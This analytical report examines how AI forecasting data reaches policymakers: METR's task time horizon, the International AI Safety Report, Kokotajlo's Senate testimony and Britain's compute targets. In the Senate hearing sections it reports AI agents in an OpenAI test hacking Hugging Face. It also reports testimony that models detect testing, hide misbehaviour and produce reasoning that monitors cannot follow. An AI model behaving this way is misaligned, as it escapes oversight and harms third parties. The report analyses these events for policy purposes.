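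The Australian Government's web page *International AI safety report 2026*, updated in June 2026, summarizes the international report's findings and names Australia's panel member, Liming Zhu, and the Australian organizations that contributed. As with the AI Index, this is better evidence that the report was distributed than that it was used. The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations for officials to adopt or reject, so its influence is hard to trace. Its most likely effect is the gradual change in thinking that Weiss called enlightenment.

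Chapter 1 of the International AI Safety Report names METR only in the references, not in the running text. If a ministry took the seven-month doubling time from the chapter and cited the report, its readers would see a source backed by 29 countries, and would have to look up a numbered reference to learn that the figure came from one nonprofit's tests on 170 tasks.

### The UN's scientific panel

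The UN now has its own body for assessing AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has a broader remit than the Safety Report. Its *Preliminary Report* came out on July 1, 2026, just before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's members come from all five UN regions, and its seven subjects include agriculture, human rights, culture, child safety and the trajectory of AI. Trend data like Epoch's and METR's are directly relevant to only some of these subjects. Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the Safety Report partly to complement the UN panel's work.

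The Safety Report and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describe the policymaker's problem in similar terms. In the Safety Report's "evidence dilemma", governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and governments that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. The Panel emphasizes the risk of waiting, warning that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. This emphasis gives forecasts more weight, because a government that can't wait for evidence of harm has to act on estimates of what is coming.

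Agreement between the two reports is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the bodies behind them overlap. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026), and the UN and the OECD each nominated a member of the Safety Report's advisory panel. The UN panel's next annual report is due for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, and the panel plans to publish shorter briefs on fast-moving issues before then.

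## How did METR's task time horizon become a policy figure?

The seven-month doubling time in the International AI Safety Report comes from a measure that METR introduced in March 2025. David Rein, one of the researchers who developed it, explained the motive in Filan's interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. An ordinary benchmark contains questions of roughly similar difficulty. At first models fail most of them, later models pass nearly all of them, and then researchers need a harder test, so nobody could put a 2019 model and a 2025 model on the same scale. METR solved this by grading tasks by how long they take a skilled person.

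### How METR measures it

METR starts by choosing tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as identifying which of several files probably contains a password, take people a few seconds. A medium-length task is writing 20 or 30 lines of code to process a small data file. One of the longest is repairing a neural network after someone has scrambled its embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent words. Rein says this takes a machine-learning engineer roughly eight hours to do decently. Every task has clear instructions, and a program can score the result.

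METR then pays skilled professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of their successful attempts, which limits the effect of one very slow person. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours, whereas an ordinary average would be two and a half. For tasks without reliable times, METR uses experts' estimates or times from its quality checks. On its results page, METR compares the people it times to new hires or freelancers, who don't know the project. Someone already familiar with the project would probably be faster.

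Next, an AI agent (a model with software that lets it use tools) makes six independent attempts at each task. METR's staff look for cheating, such as exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and check that the agent had enough computing budget to finish. Then they fit a curve to the results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and b is how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. The curve is logistic in the logarithm of t, so doubling a task's length reduces the odds of success by the same factor whether the task takes two minutes or two hours.

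The following numbers are invented. Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks of each length, six times each.

| Human time | Successes out of 60 | Success rate | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 53 | 88% | 89% |
| 30 minutes | 47 | 78% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 42 | 70% | 67% |
| 2 hours | 30 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 19 | 32% | 33% |
| 8 hours | 12 | 20% | 20% |

The best fit has h = 120 minutes and b = 1, so the 50% horizon is two hours. The 80% horizon is 30 minutes, because t / h has to be one quarter. A second agent with the same 50% horizon but a steeper curve (b = 2) would have an 80% horizon of an hour. At 99% success, the first agent's horizon would be about 73 seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them accurately, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

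The gap is similar for real models. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of two hours and 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to METR results quoted in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon of about two hours therefore does not mean that the model has an even chance of success on every two-hour task.

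Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's 50% horizon against its release date and fits a straight line to find the trend. If the line rises from 30 minutes to two hours in a year, the horizon has doubled twice, so the doubling time is six months.

### From seven months to under four

The first version of METR's time horizon measure gave a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. It runs on Inspect, open-source testing software from the UK's AI Security Institute. METR attributes only a small part of the changes in its estimates to the new software.

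| | Original version | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of these, timed on people | 6 | 5 |
| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days, using original estimates for the oldest models |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

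The ranges are METR's confidence intervals. Both versions show faster growth in recent years, so the new tasks don't fully explain the speed-up, but they did make it look larger. The doubling time since 2023 fell by about a fifth even though METR mostly remeasured the same models. METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and says it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

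In METR's update of November 20, 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold a year. That rate is between the ones Time Horizon 1.1 gave for the periods since 2023 and since 2024. The new estimate supports the faster trend but isn't evidence of a further speed-up.

METR needed the update because the agents it tested were completing nearly all of its tasks. The fit depends on where success gives way to failure, and that point is hard to locate when an agent rarely fails. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, already described the enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, describes the result for one model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which has an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval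 from 5.3 to 66 hours. She doesn't take the 12 hours literally, but she still thinks her January forecast, a median of 24 hours for the best model at the end of 2026, was much too conservative.

The November update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that progress on some capabilities is still exponential but that models are weaker at tasks requiring judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One explanation is that developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and works best when a computer can check them. A computer can easily check code and mathematics,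 but not the choice of a new research direction.

### Why officials could use it

Rein says METR wanted the measure to be intuitive and directly connected to work that people do. An official who hears that an AI agent can do a two-hour task doesn't need to know what was in the test. A benchmark score of 80% means little without that knowledge, and someone also has to explain why next year's models get a different test.

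Officials use the trend in training compute in a similar way. In *24 Months*, Britain's technology secretary, Kendall, opens with compute growth of four to five times a year and warns that countries don't benefit from waiting during such periods. But the public and most ministries want to know what a model can do, and task length is closer to that than compute, which is an input to the model.

Readers can also use the doubling time to estimate when agents might manage tasks that take a person a week or a month. It is easier to convert into a date than any other number in the field, which is probably a large part of its appeal. This ease can also lead readers to forget that the date assumes the trend will continue.

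Intermediaries have encouraged policymakers to look at METR's task time horizon. Philip Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* makes four "policy-relevant observations" about the chart, beginning with the speed of progress. Fox argues that although horizons are shorter at 80% success, they still grow exponentially. He also warns that the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 is probably noisy.

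Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England used the trend in *Agents of change*, a 2026 speech about AI in finance. She said that the length of software task that AI models could complete was doubling about every seven months in 2019 and about every four months in 2024, and that the spring's advances in models that find cybersecurity weaknesses suggested an even faster pace. She concluded that an already exponential increase appeared to be accelerating, and that central banks should prepare for more technological surprises.

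The figures match METR's, although METR's seven months is the average doubling time for 2019 to 2025, not the doubling time in 2019. The advances in cybersecurity are a different kind of evidence, because finding more weaknesses doesn't by itself show that the doubling time has changed.

In the text published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS, 2026), Breeden argues that central banks have to enable responsible adoption of AI as well as manage its risks, and should also let AI transform how they do that job. The doubling time supports the urgency of this work but gives little guidance on how a central bank should do it.

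A senior central banker used the trend here, but that isn't evidence that it changed the Bank's policy. Breeden said she and her colleagues had been surprised that spring, so the new models may have made more of an impression on them than the chart did. If so, the chart helped them describe a change they had already noticed. It also gave them a reason to expect the change to continue, which one surprising model would not have done.

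Government announcements now also cite doubling times for task length. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government press release, gives a doubling time of roughly eight months for some cyber tasks under the heading "Pace of change". The figure comes from the institute's own report. The resemblance to METR's measure suggests that METR has influenced how officials describe AI progress even where they don't use its numbers, though the institute could have arrived at the same format independently.

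### Can the number bear the weight?

Officials usually quote the doubling time, which is more reliable than the horizon of any particular model. If METR's human times were all twice as long as they should be, every horizon would be too long by the same factor, but the doubling time wouldn't change. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much errors in the human times affect the results. METR treats these times as exact, even when only a few people attempted a task or nobody completed it. Allowing for that uncertainty changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much more sensitive. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

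The doubling time could be biased if the people who attempted the harder tasks were also more skilled, because their times would make those tasks look shorter than they should. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR. Filan described a related problem to Rein. For people with the relevant skill, solving a simple differential equation may take no longer than multiplying two-digit numbers, yet most people would call the equation harder.

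Rein answered that METR deliberately tries to leave expertise out of the measure. Models could already answer olympiad mathematics questions that very few people can, but they still failed at ordinary jobs with many steps. He thinks task length is closer to the number of actions a job requires, and perhaps to an agent's ability to act on its own, though he calls this an open question. The models' failure at jobs with many steps is a good reason to measure time, but leaving out expertise means that the time horizon isn't a general measure of intelligence.

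In a statistical re-analysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) challenges the assumption that multiplying task length by a given factor always adds the same amount of difficulty. He used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate from the data how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans. Difficulty for AI hardly increased between two minutes and 30 minutes, but rose steadily outside that range. Extending a time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

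This could explain some of the recent speed-up. In Time Horizon 1.1, GPT-4 has a horizon of under four minutes, GPT-4o, from 2024, has one of about five or six, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, has one of about an hour. The trends since 2023 and since 2024 therefore both begin in the range where gains were easiest. But horizons have kept growing quickly well beyond 30 minutes, so the easier early gains can't be the whole explanation. This objection applies more to Breeden's claim that progress is accelerating than to the claim that progress is fast.

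It is unclear whether the faster rate will last. METR prefers an exponential trend because it fits the data for 2019 to early 2025 better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It rejects a curve that levels off because it has seen no sign of slowing, and because small differences in the data would lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. These are good reasons for describing past progress as exponential, but they don't show how long the exponential trend will continue.

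An outside analysis of the January release, *METR Time Horizons*, put growth at about tenfold a year but predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. It attributed the fast growth to reinforcement learning, which developers had been able to expand quickly because it started from a small share of their computing, but which they can't keep multiplying once that share is large. METR's November figure is also about tenfold a year, so the predicted return to a seven-month doubling time hasn't shown up yet, although a trend fitted over several years can hide a recent slowdown.

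Some commenters on that analysis thought the slowdown was already visible in the 80% horizons, which seemed to have returned to their earlier rate of growth after OpenAI's o3 model. METR maintains that the 50% and 80% trends are very similar. Which figure is more useful to an official depends on what happens when the AI fails. A programmer can often test code and throw away a bad attempt, so an agent that succeeds half the time may still be useful. The 80% figure is a better guide to work where mistakes are serious or hard to notice.

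A criticism that is harder to dismiss is that the chart overestimates what AI can do outside software, because developers concentrate on programming. Rein called this concern basically legitimate. METR chose to test programming, cybersecurity and AI research partly because the risks that worry it most depend on AI's skills in those fields, and partly because results there are easier to check. In follow-up research, METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A labor ministry could therefore reasonably conclude from the chart that AI is improving quickly in many fields, but not that an agent with an eight-hour horizon can do a day of an accountant's work.

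Real work is also messier than METR's tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares estimated time horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. For the leading models on September 1, he gives an estimate of 26.7 hours, while the figure in OpenAI's data works out to about 12 minutes. He also says that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. If that holds up, it would undermine the estimated doubling time as well as the estimated length of the horizons.

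The comparison is weaker than it looks because METR didn't measure the longer horizons. Naam used estimates converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and METR considers even its own measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Four months is also a short period for measuring a trend. But even if the conversion were wrong by a factor of five, the gap would still be more than sixfold, so Naam's main point about messy work probably holds.

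METR largely agrees about the gap. Its original paper found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and a later study found that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score. The open-ended tasks in the November update are an attempt to measure this directly. Newsroom America reported that Sayash Kapoor, the skeptic who helped write the International AI Safety Report, welcomed them and wasn't surprised by how poorly the models did.

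METR has also tried to measure AI's effect on real work by timing programmers with and without it. It found that models from early 2025 slowed experienced programmers down. In its progress report a year later, METR said that newer models seemed to speed developers up materially. It could no longer say by how much, because some developers refused to take part or held back the work they expected AI to help with most. Others now ran several agents at once, so the time spent on a task was no longer a good measure of how much they got done.

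## What do forecasters and trend researchers tell legislatures?

On September 30, 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project told a US Senate subcommittee that companies might automate AI research "any year now". He guessed there was about a 50% chance of this happening by the end of 2028. A hearing, unlike a citation, lets legislators question the forecaster directly about an estimate, but the senators mostly wanted to discuss something else.

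### Kokotajlo's evidence to the Senate

The subcommittee met because, in July, AI agents undergoing an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code. The hearing's official page, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026), lists the witnesses but not which party chose them. Kokotajlo appeared with Chris Painter, the president of METR; Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception; Paul Ohm, a law professor; and Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity firm.

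The Republican chairman, Josh Hawley, also invited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who declined. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that it had received the invitation only the Friday before and had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks. Few forecasters can get that many meetings, so a public hearing is probably worth more to them than to OpenAI.

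Kokotajlo submitted written testimony and spoke for five minutes. *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) is the published spoken version. Two of its sentences concern the date, and most of the rest is about why people might lose control of AI systems that do AI research. He said that AIs increasingly know when someone is testing them, that their written reasoning is becoming less informative, and that they are becoming good enough at hacking to hide evidence of misbehavior.

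Kokotajlo's main support for his 50% estimate was that AI already writes almost all the code at companies like Anthropic and OpenAI, which have started training AIs to do the whole research process. This is good evidence that automation has begun, but it doesn't establish when it will be complete, because the remaining work may be harder to automate than coding was. He said it was unclear when the companies would succeed, and he called the 50% a personal guess.

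Other people close to the work also expect full automation. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research. The signers claimed that the companies are close to fully automating this research, according to *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026). *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop about the question, is more cautious. It attributes to "some observers" the view that AI's growing role in research means full automation is on the way.

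Kokotajlo also quoted Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher who says he barely looks at raw code anymore. Selsam's *Personal Statement on AI Risk* supports Kokotajlo's warning about control but gives less support to the rest of his case. Selsam writes that current algorithms seem far inferior to humans in important ways, above all in how much data they need to become competent. He doesn't think this makes them much less dangerous, but it is a reason to be unsure about the date. He also thinks that merely pacing AI development, which Kokotajlo asked the government to make companies do, won't adequately limit the long-term risk.

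The spoken statement left out the AI Futures Project's usual condition that nobody deliberately slows AI development. If the same condition applied to Kokotajlo's 50%, he was estimating what would happen if Congress ignored his advice. A senator who didn't know this could easily have thought that Congress couldn't change the date.

### What he asked for and what followed

The first of Kokotajlo's two requests was for much more transparency. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that he wanted companies to be required to give third parties their incident logs, the amount of compute they devote to controlling AI, and the information needed to measure and predict AI's improvement. This information would help Congress and also forecasting groups, whose estimates suffer without it.

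The second was to move compute away from AI research. Kokotajlo cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use around half their compute for it and suggested 10% as an example of a lower share, which would be a fivefold cut. If a company's total compute doubled every seven months, as the world's stock of AI chips has since 2022, its research compute would return to the old level in about 16 months even with the 10% limit in place. Congress would therefore have to decide how to use the extra time.

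The senators' reported questions were mostly about liability, competition with China, and disclosure. Hawley wanted companies to pay for the damage their agents cause. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) describes a dispute over whether stricter rules would let China overtake the United States. Joni Ernst, a Republican, said China wouldn't pause if America did. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet so severely, would let rogue agents loose in its own economy.

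A forecast that AI research will soon be automated gives senators who fear losing control of AI a reason to slow development down, and senators who fear that China will get there first a reason to speed it up. A more precise date wouldn't settle which group is right.

The day after the hearing, Hawley and a Democrat, Chris Murphy, introduced a bill to make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). At the hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal had promoted an existing bill by Hawley to set up a government testing program. The table compares the witnesses' requests with press descriptions of the two bills.

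| Witness | Request | Closest provision |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Move compute away from AI research | None described |
| Kokotajlo and Painter | More disclosure by AI companies | None described |
| Hobbhahn | Give independent researchers employee-level access to test models | A Department of Energy program to test advanced AI |
| Ohm | Hold developers liable for serious harm even without proof of fault | Liability for reckless design |

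Ohm's request is fairly close to the Hawley–Murphy bill, but even he wanted a stricter rule than liability for recklessness. The timing also counts against the witnesses' influence, because Hawley had announced his liability bill the day before they spoke and had opened an investigation into OpenAI earlier in September. This looks like what Weiss calls political use.

The prospects for a broader law were poor in any case. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported the day before the hearing that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November elections. In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, the Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues for a special committee of both chambers to deal with automated AI research. This shows that automated AI research, which Kokotajlo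 put odds on, has become a subject for legislation, but he can't take sole credit because 1,300 company employees raised it too.

### The reception of *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo was already known in Washington for *AI 2027*, the scenario his group published in April 2025. The next month, Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. Ernst gave the same reason to the subcommittee 16 months later.

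Vance's remark is unusually direct evidence that a forecast reached a senior official, but much weaker evidence that it changed his views, since concern about China was common in Washington long before *AI 2027*. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* describes a 2025 hearing at which members of the House discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. They could have got the idea from *AI 2027*, but also from AI companies, which had been talking about AGI for years.

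Kokotajlo's group has moved its estimates both later and earlier, and its forecasts cover different events. Readers who still associate him with 2027 may therefore be relying on an outdated forecast.

| Forecast | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | AI programs better than the best humans | Early 2027 in the scenario |
| Before the first update of 2026 | "Automated Coder" | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo's median) |
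| First update of 2026 | "Automated Coder" | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| Senate statement, September 30, 2026 | AI does the whole research process | About 50% by the end of 2028 |
| AI Futures Project, November 10, 2026 | "Superhuman AI Researcher" | 2027 |
| Kokotajlo in a debate, November 27, 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |

The group's November forecast made the Senate figure out of date within six weeks. By the end of that month, Kokotajlo gave a more demanding event a higher probability than he had given senators for the original one, with the same deadline. These revisions are reasonable responses to new evidence, but a staff member who looks up the testimony in 2027 will still find the September number.

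### Who testifies, and who quotes the data

Trend researchers also testify about specific incidents. Painter testified about the Hugging Face incident, which two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research had investigated for six days, according to Platformer. He told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, that roughly 1,200 had joined a shared message board, and that about 700 had taken part in the attack. Kokotajlo's "about a thousand strong" is a fair summary, though it falls between the number on the board and the number of attackers. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reported that Painter also called for more public disclosure.

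Painter's numbers are about an incident that had already happened, which Liu calls the hearing's central example. Describing an incident requires no assumptions about the future, and a senator can repeat the story to voters. Senators probably took the forecast more seriously because the incident had already made them worry about AI agents.

Hobbhahn, who is both an evaluator and a forecaster, was one of four authors of a paper forecasting what AI agents will be able to do. Meserole (2026) cited the paper in testimony to the House that June, three months before Hobbhahn himself appeared before Congress. Meserole's organization, the Frontier Model Forum, represents AI developers, so in this case an industry body presented an outside group's forecast to Congress.

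Much of Hobbhahn's own evidence came from the companies. *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026), his account of the hearing, cites Anthropic's finding that Claude could make the training code for a small model run 52 times as fast in April 2026, up from three times in May 2025. This roughly 17-fold improvement was on one task and doesn't mean that AI research at Anthropic had become 17 times as fast. METR's November figure for the company's overall progress was far smaller.

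Company employees can also influence legislators without appearing before them. In his letter opening the investigation, Hawley quoted three Anthropic researchers who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). Employees know things that outsiders don't, but their probabilities are no easier to verify than Kokotajlo's. At the hearing Hawley said he wasn't sure AI would cause human extinction, so he seems to have used the figure more to support his argument than as an estimate of the risk.

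Advocates usually have a conclusion they want the legislature to reach. *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (Bourgon, 2023) argued to senators that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable AI. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has warned about this for many years. Kokotajlo is partly an advocate, since he gave a forecast and asked for policies in the same five minutes. Senators had reason to ask for the forecast and the policy requests separately, though combining them doesn't discredit the forecast.

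Other witnesses give testimony that does not depend on forecast dates. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, described to a Senate subcommittee problems that AGI would cause. A defense ministry could prepare for most of them without knowing what year AGI will arrive. In *Testimony of Dr. Terence Tao*, Tao (2026), a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, told a House subcommittee on December 1 that AI had already solved many long-standing problems in mathematics and that human understanding was lagging behind.

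Legislators also hear from researchers in private. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* announced an hour-long session for senators from both parties on September 16, with METR's Ajeya Cotra, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and the physicist Max Tegmark. Senators may ask franker questions in private than at a public hearing.

In Britain, by contrast, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) announced invitations to the four companies and the government's AI Security Institute for a session on October 13, but none to a forecasting group. The companies have the information outsiders are trying to estimate, but all four also have an interest in how the committee understands it.

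### Written consultations

In a written consultation, researchers can explain their methods and give ranges for their estimates, and their responses reach officials who are still drafting. But the influence of these responses is hard to measure. The White House received more than 10,000 responses for its 2025 AI Action Plan, so a match between the final text and one group's request is weak evidence of that group's influence unless the request was very unusual. Responses to the Commerce Department's 2024 proposed rule on reporting by AI developers provide even less evidence, because Trump revoked the executive order behind the rule before the department had finished writing it.

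The EU's consultation on general-purpose AI was better suited to trend data. The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* set out a draft approach and asked for responses by May 22, 2025. The draft set the threshold for general-purpose models at 10^22 FLOP, on the grounds that models with a billion parameters typically used about that much. The Commission warned that this number in particular was likely to change.

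A respondent could check this with the usual formula of six operations per parameter per token. A billion-parameter model reaches 10^22 FLOP after about 1.7 trillion tokens and 10^23, the figure in the final guidelines, after about 17 trillion. The right threshold therefore depended largely on how much data developers now use to train small models, a question that a database like Epoch AI's can answer. Officials had to make a narrow technical decision by a deadline with incomplete information, the conditions under which Weiss thought research could have a direct effect.

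The tenfold increase after the consultation is good evidence that the Commission was open to changing its draft, but it isn't enough to determine who persuaded the Commission. The Joint Research Centre was supplying scientific evidence for the same guidelines, so a researcher could have influenced the number without submitting a response. To credit a particular submission, one would need to show that it contained the argument the Commission later gave, and preferably that an official had recorded where the argument came from.

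### What happens to uncertainty

Kokotajlo expressed his estimate as a probability, which is better than giving a year, but a single probability still leaves out most of the forecast. In this invented example, two forecasters both give a 50% chance by the end of 2028.

| Chance of automated AI research | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027 | 10% | 40% |
| By the end of 2028 | 50% | 50% |
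| By the end of 2035 | 95% | 60% |

The first forecaster sees a 10% chance that a law taking effect in January 2028 comes too late, and the second sees a 40% chance. The second also thinks it quite likely that nothing of the kind will have happened by 2035, and so should care more about whether the law does harm in the meantime. Senators who know only the 50% can't tell which forecast they have heard, and Kokotajlo could have avoided this by reading out three probabilities instead of one, which would have taken about ten seconds.

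Hobbhahn apparently gave the same date as Kokotajlo, but he gave no odds. Liu reports him saying that leading companies "could" develop fully automated AI researchers within two years. "Could" is compatible with a chance of 5% or 80%, so the two witnesses may disagree about how likely this is.

Reporters then drop more of the qualifications. Kokotajlo said that if companies automated AI research, they would have swarms of agents hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face. He gave even odds that they would do so by the end of 2028. LaCasse wrote that AI-written code "will eventually produce" such swarms, leaving out both the condition and the odds.

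The choice of witnesses also affects how much uncertainty legislators hear. In the US Congress, the majority party usually chooses most of the witnesses and the minority gets at least one. Party made less difference than usual here, since Hawley disagreed with much of his own party about regulation. The subject probably mattered more, because a chairman who holds a hearing called "Rogue AI" will tend to invite people who worry about rogue AI. LaCasse found that the witnesses mostly agreed that AI would outgrow its developers' control, but given how witnesses are chosen, their agreement is weak evidence of what researchers in general think.

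A different panel could have shown senators the range of forecasts. In the November debate in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo put the chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 at over 50%, while Ege Erdil, formerly of Epoch AI, put it at around 20%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Both agreed that either probability was high enough to require serious planning. That agreement would have been worth hearing in the Senate, because it suggests that some decisions don't depend on which forecaster is right.

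Legislators sometimes acknowledge that experts disagree. *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025), the record of a September 2025 House Oversight Committee hearing, includes an opening statement that experts' estimates of when AGI will arrive range from a few years to decades. That range is too wide to plan around, but it describes expert opinion more accurately than any one witness's date.

### Can questioning correct this?

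At the September hearing, Gallego asked Hobbhahn how far AI systems were from communicating in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied, then explained that researchers studying one OpenAI model the previous year had found reasoning that was partly not in English and not fully understandable. That finding is worrying, but it concerns a single model. Quoted alone, Hobbhahn's answer would suggest something much broader, that people had already lost the ability to follow what AI systems were doing.

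The senators also asked how anyone could monitor such systems. Hobbhahn said there was no reliable technical solution yet and that training other models to interpret the reasoning seemed "very brittle".

Similar questions would have made Kokotajlo's 50% estimate more useful. A senator could have asked what Kokotajlo would count as automated AI research, and how likely he thought it was by the end of 2027 and by the end of 2035. The senator could also have asked how Kokotajlo's estimate had changed that year, whether he assumed that Congress would do nothing, and which informed forecaster disagreed with him most. Kokotajlo could have answered these questions in a few minutes, since his group publishes its definitions and revisions.

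Questioning works only if legislators know what to ask, and they spend much of their limited time stating their own positions. Staff can help by reading a witness's earlier forecasts before the hearing, and committees can send written questions afterwards, which give a forecaster room to set out a full probability distribution. Neither step would have put Altman's answers on the record, and he was the only person the subcommittee had invited who could have told it how much of OpenAI's research was already being done by AI.

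## What use do national AI strategies and export controls make of the data?

Unlike senators, who could listen to Kokotajlo's forecast and do nothing about it, ministers who buy supercomputers and officials who license chip sales have to assume some rate of AI progress, even if they don't write it down. Britain has written down several of its assumptions, so outsiders can check them.

### Britain's twentyfold target

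Matt Clifford, a technology investor, wrote the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) at the science secretary's request. He recommended expanding the AI Research Resource, a group of public supercomputers, at least 20-fold by 2030. This assumes that compute requirements will keep growing fourfold a year, a rate he gives in a footnote without a source. He may have taken it from Epoch AI, which published a similar rate of 4.1-fold in 2024, but he cites no forecasting group. He does cite Stanford's AI Index, but only for numbers of graduates.

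The growth rates in the plan don't fit together.

| Quantity in Clifford's plan | Growth over five years | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed compute requirements | 1,024× | 4× |
| Training compute of frontier models, 2019–2024 | 10,000× | 6.3× |
| Target for the AI Research Resource | 20× | 1.8× |

If requirements grew fourfold a year, they would rise 20-fold in just over two years. After five years, they would have grown about 50 times as much as the supercomputers' planned capacity. Yet Clifford wrote that the expansion was needed to keep up with expected increases in computing power. In its response to the plan, the UK government accepted the target so that the country could "keep pace".

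The target makes more sense as a way to let researchers train several AI models a year, another purpose Clifford gives. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) update puts the target at 420 exaFLOPs, or 4.2 × 10^20 operations per second. At 40% utilization, the whole resource would take about five weeks to match the training compute of Grok 4, a 2025 model. It would take longer if the government's figure is for lower-precision arithmetic than the training requires.

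The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Compute Evidence Annex* (2025) later gave a different reason for the target. The department had commissioned the consultancy McKinsey to model demand, and McKinsey projected that the public sector's need for AI compute would rise 22-fold between 2024 and 2030, but only if demand was high. The annex states that this surge "underpins" the 20-fold target, yet it also uses business statistics from July 2025, six months after Clifford's plan came out. McKinsey might have shared early results with Clifford, though he mentions only the fourfold growth rate. The order of publication looks more like what Weiss called political use.

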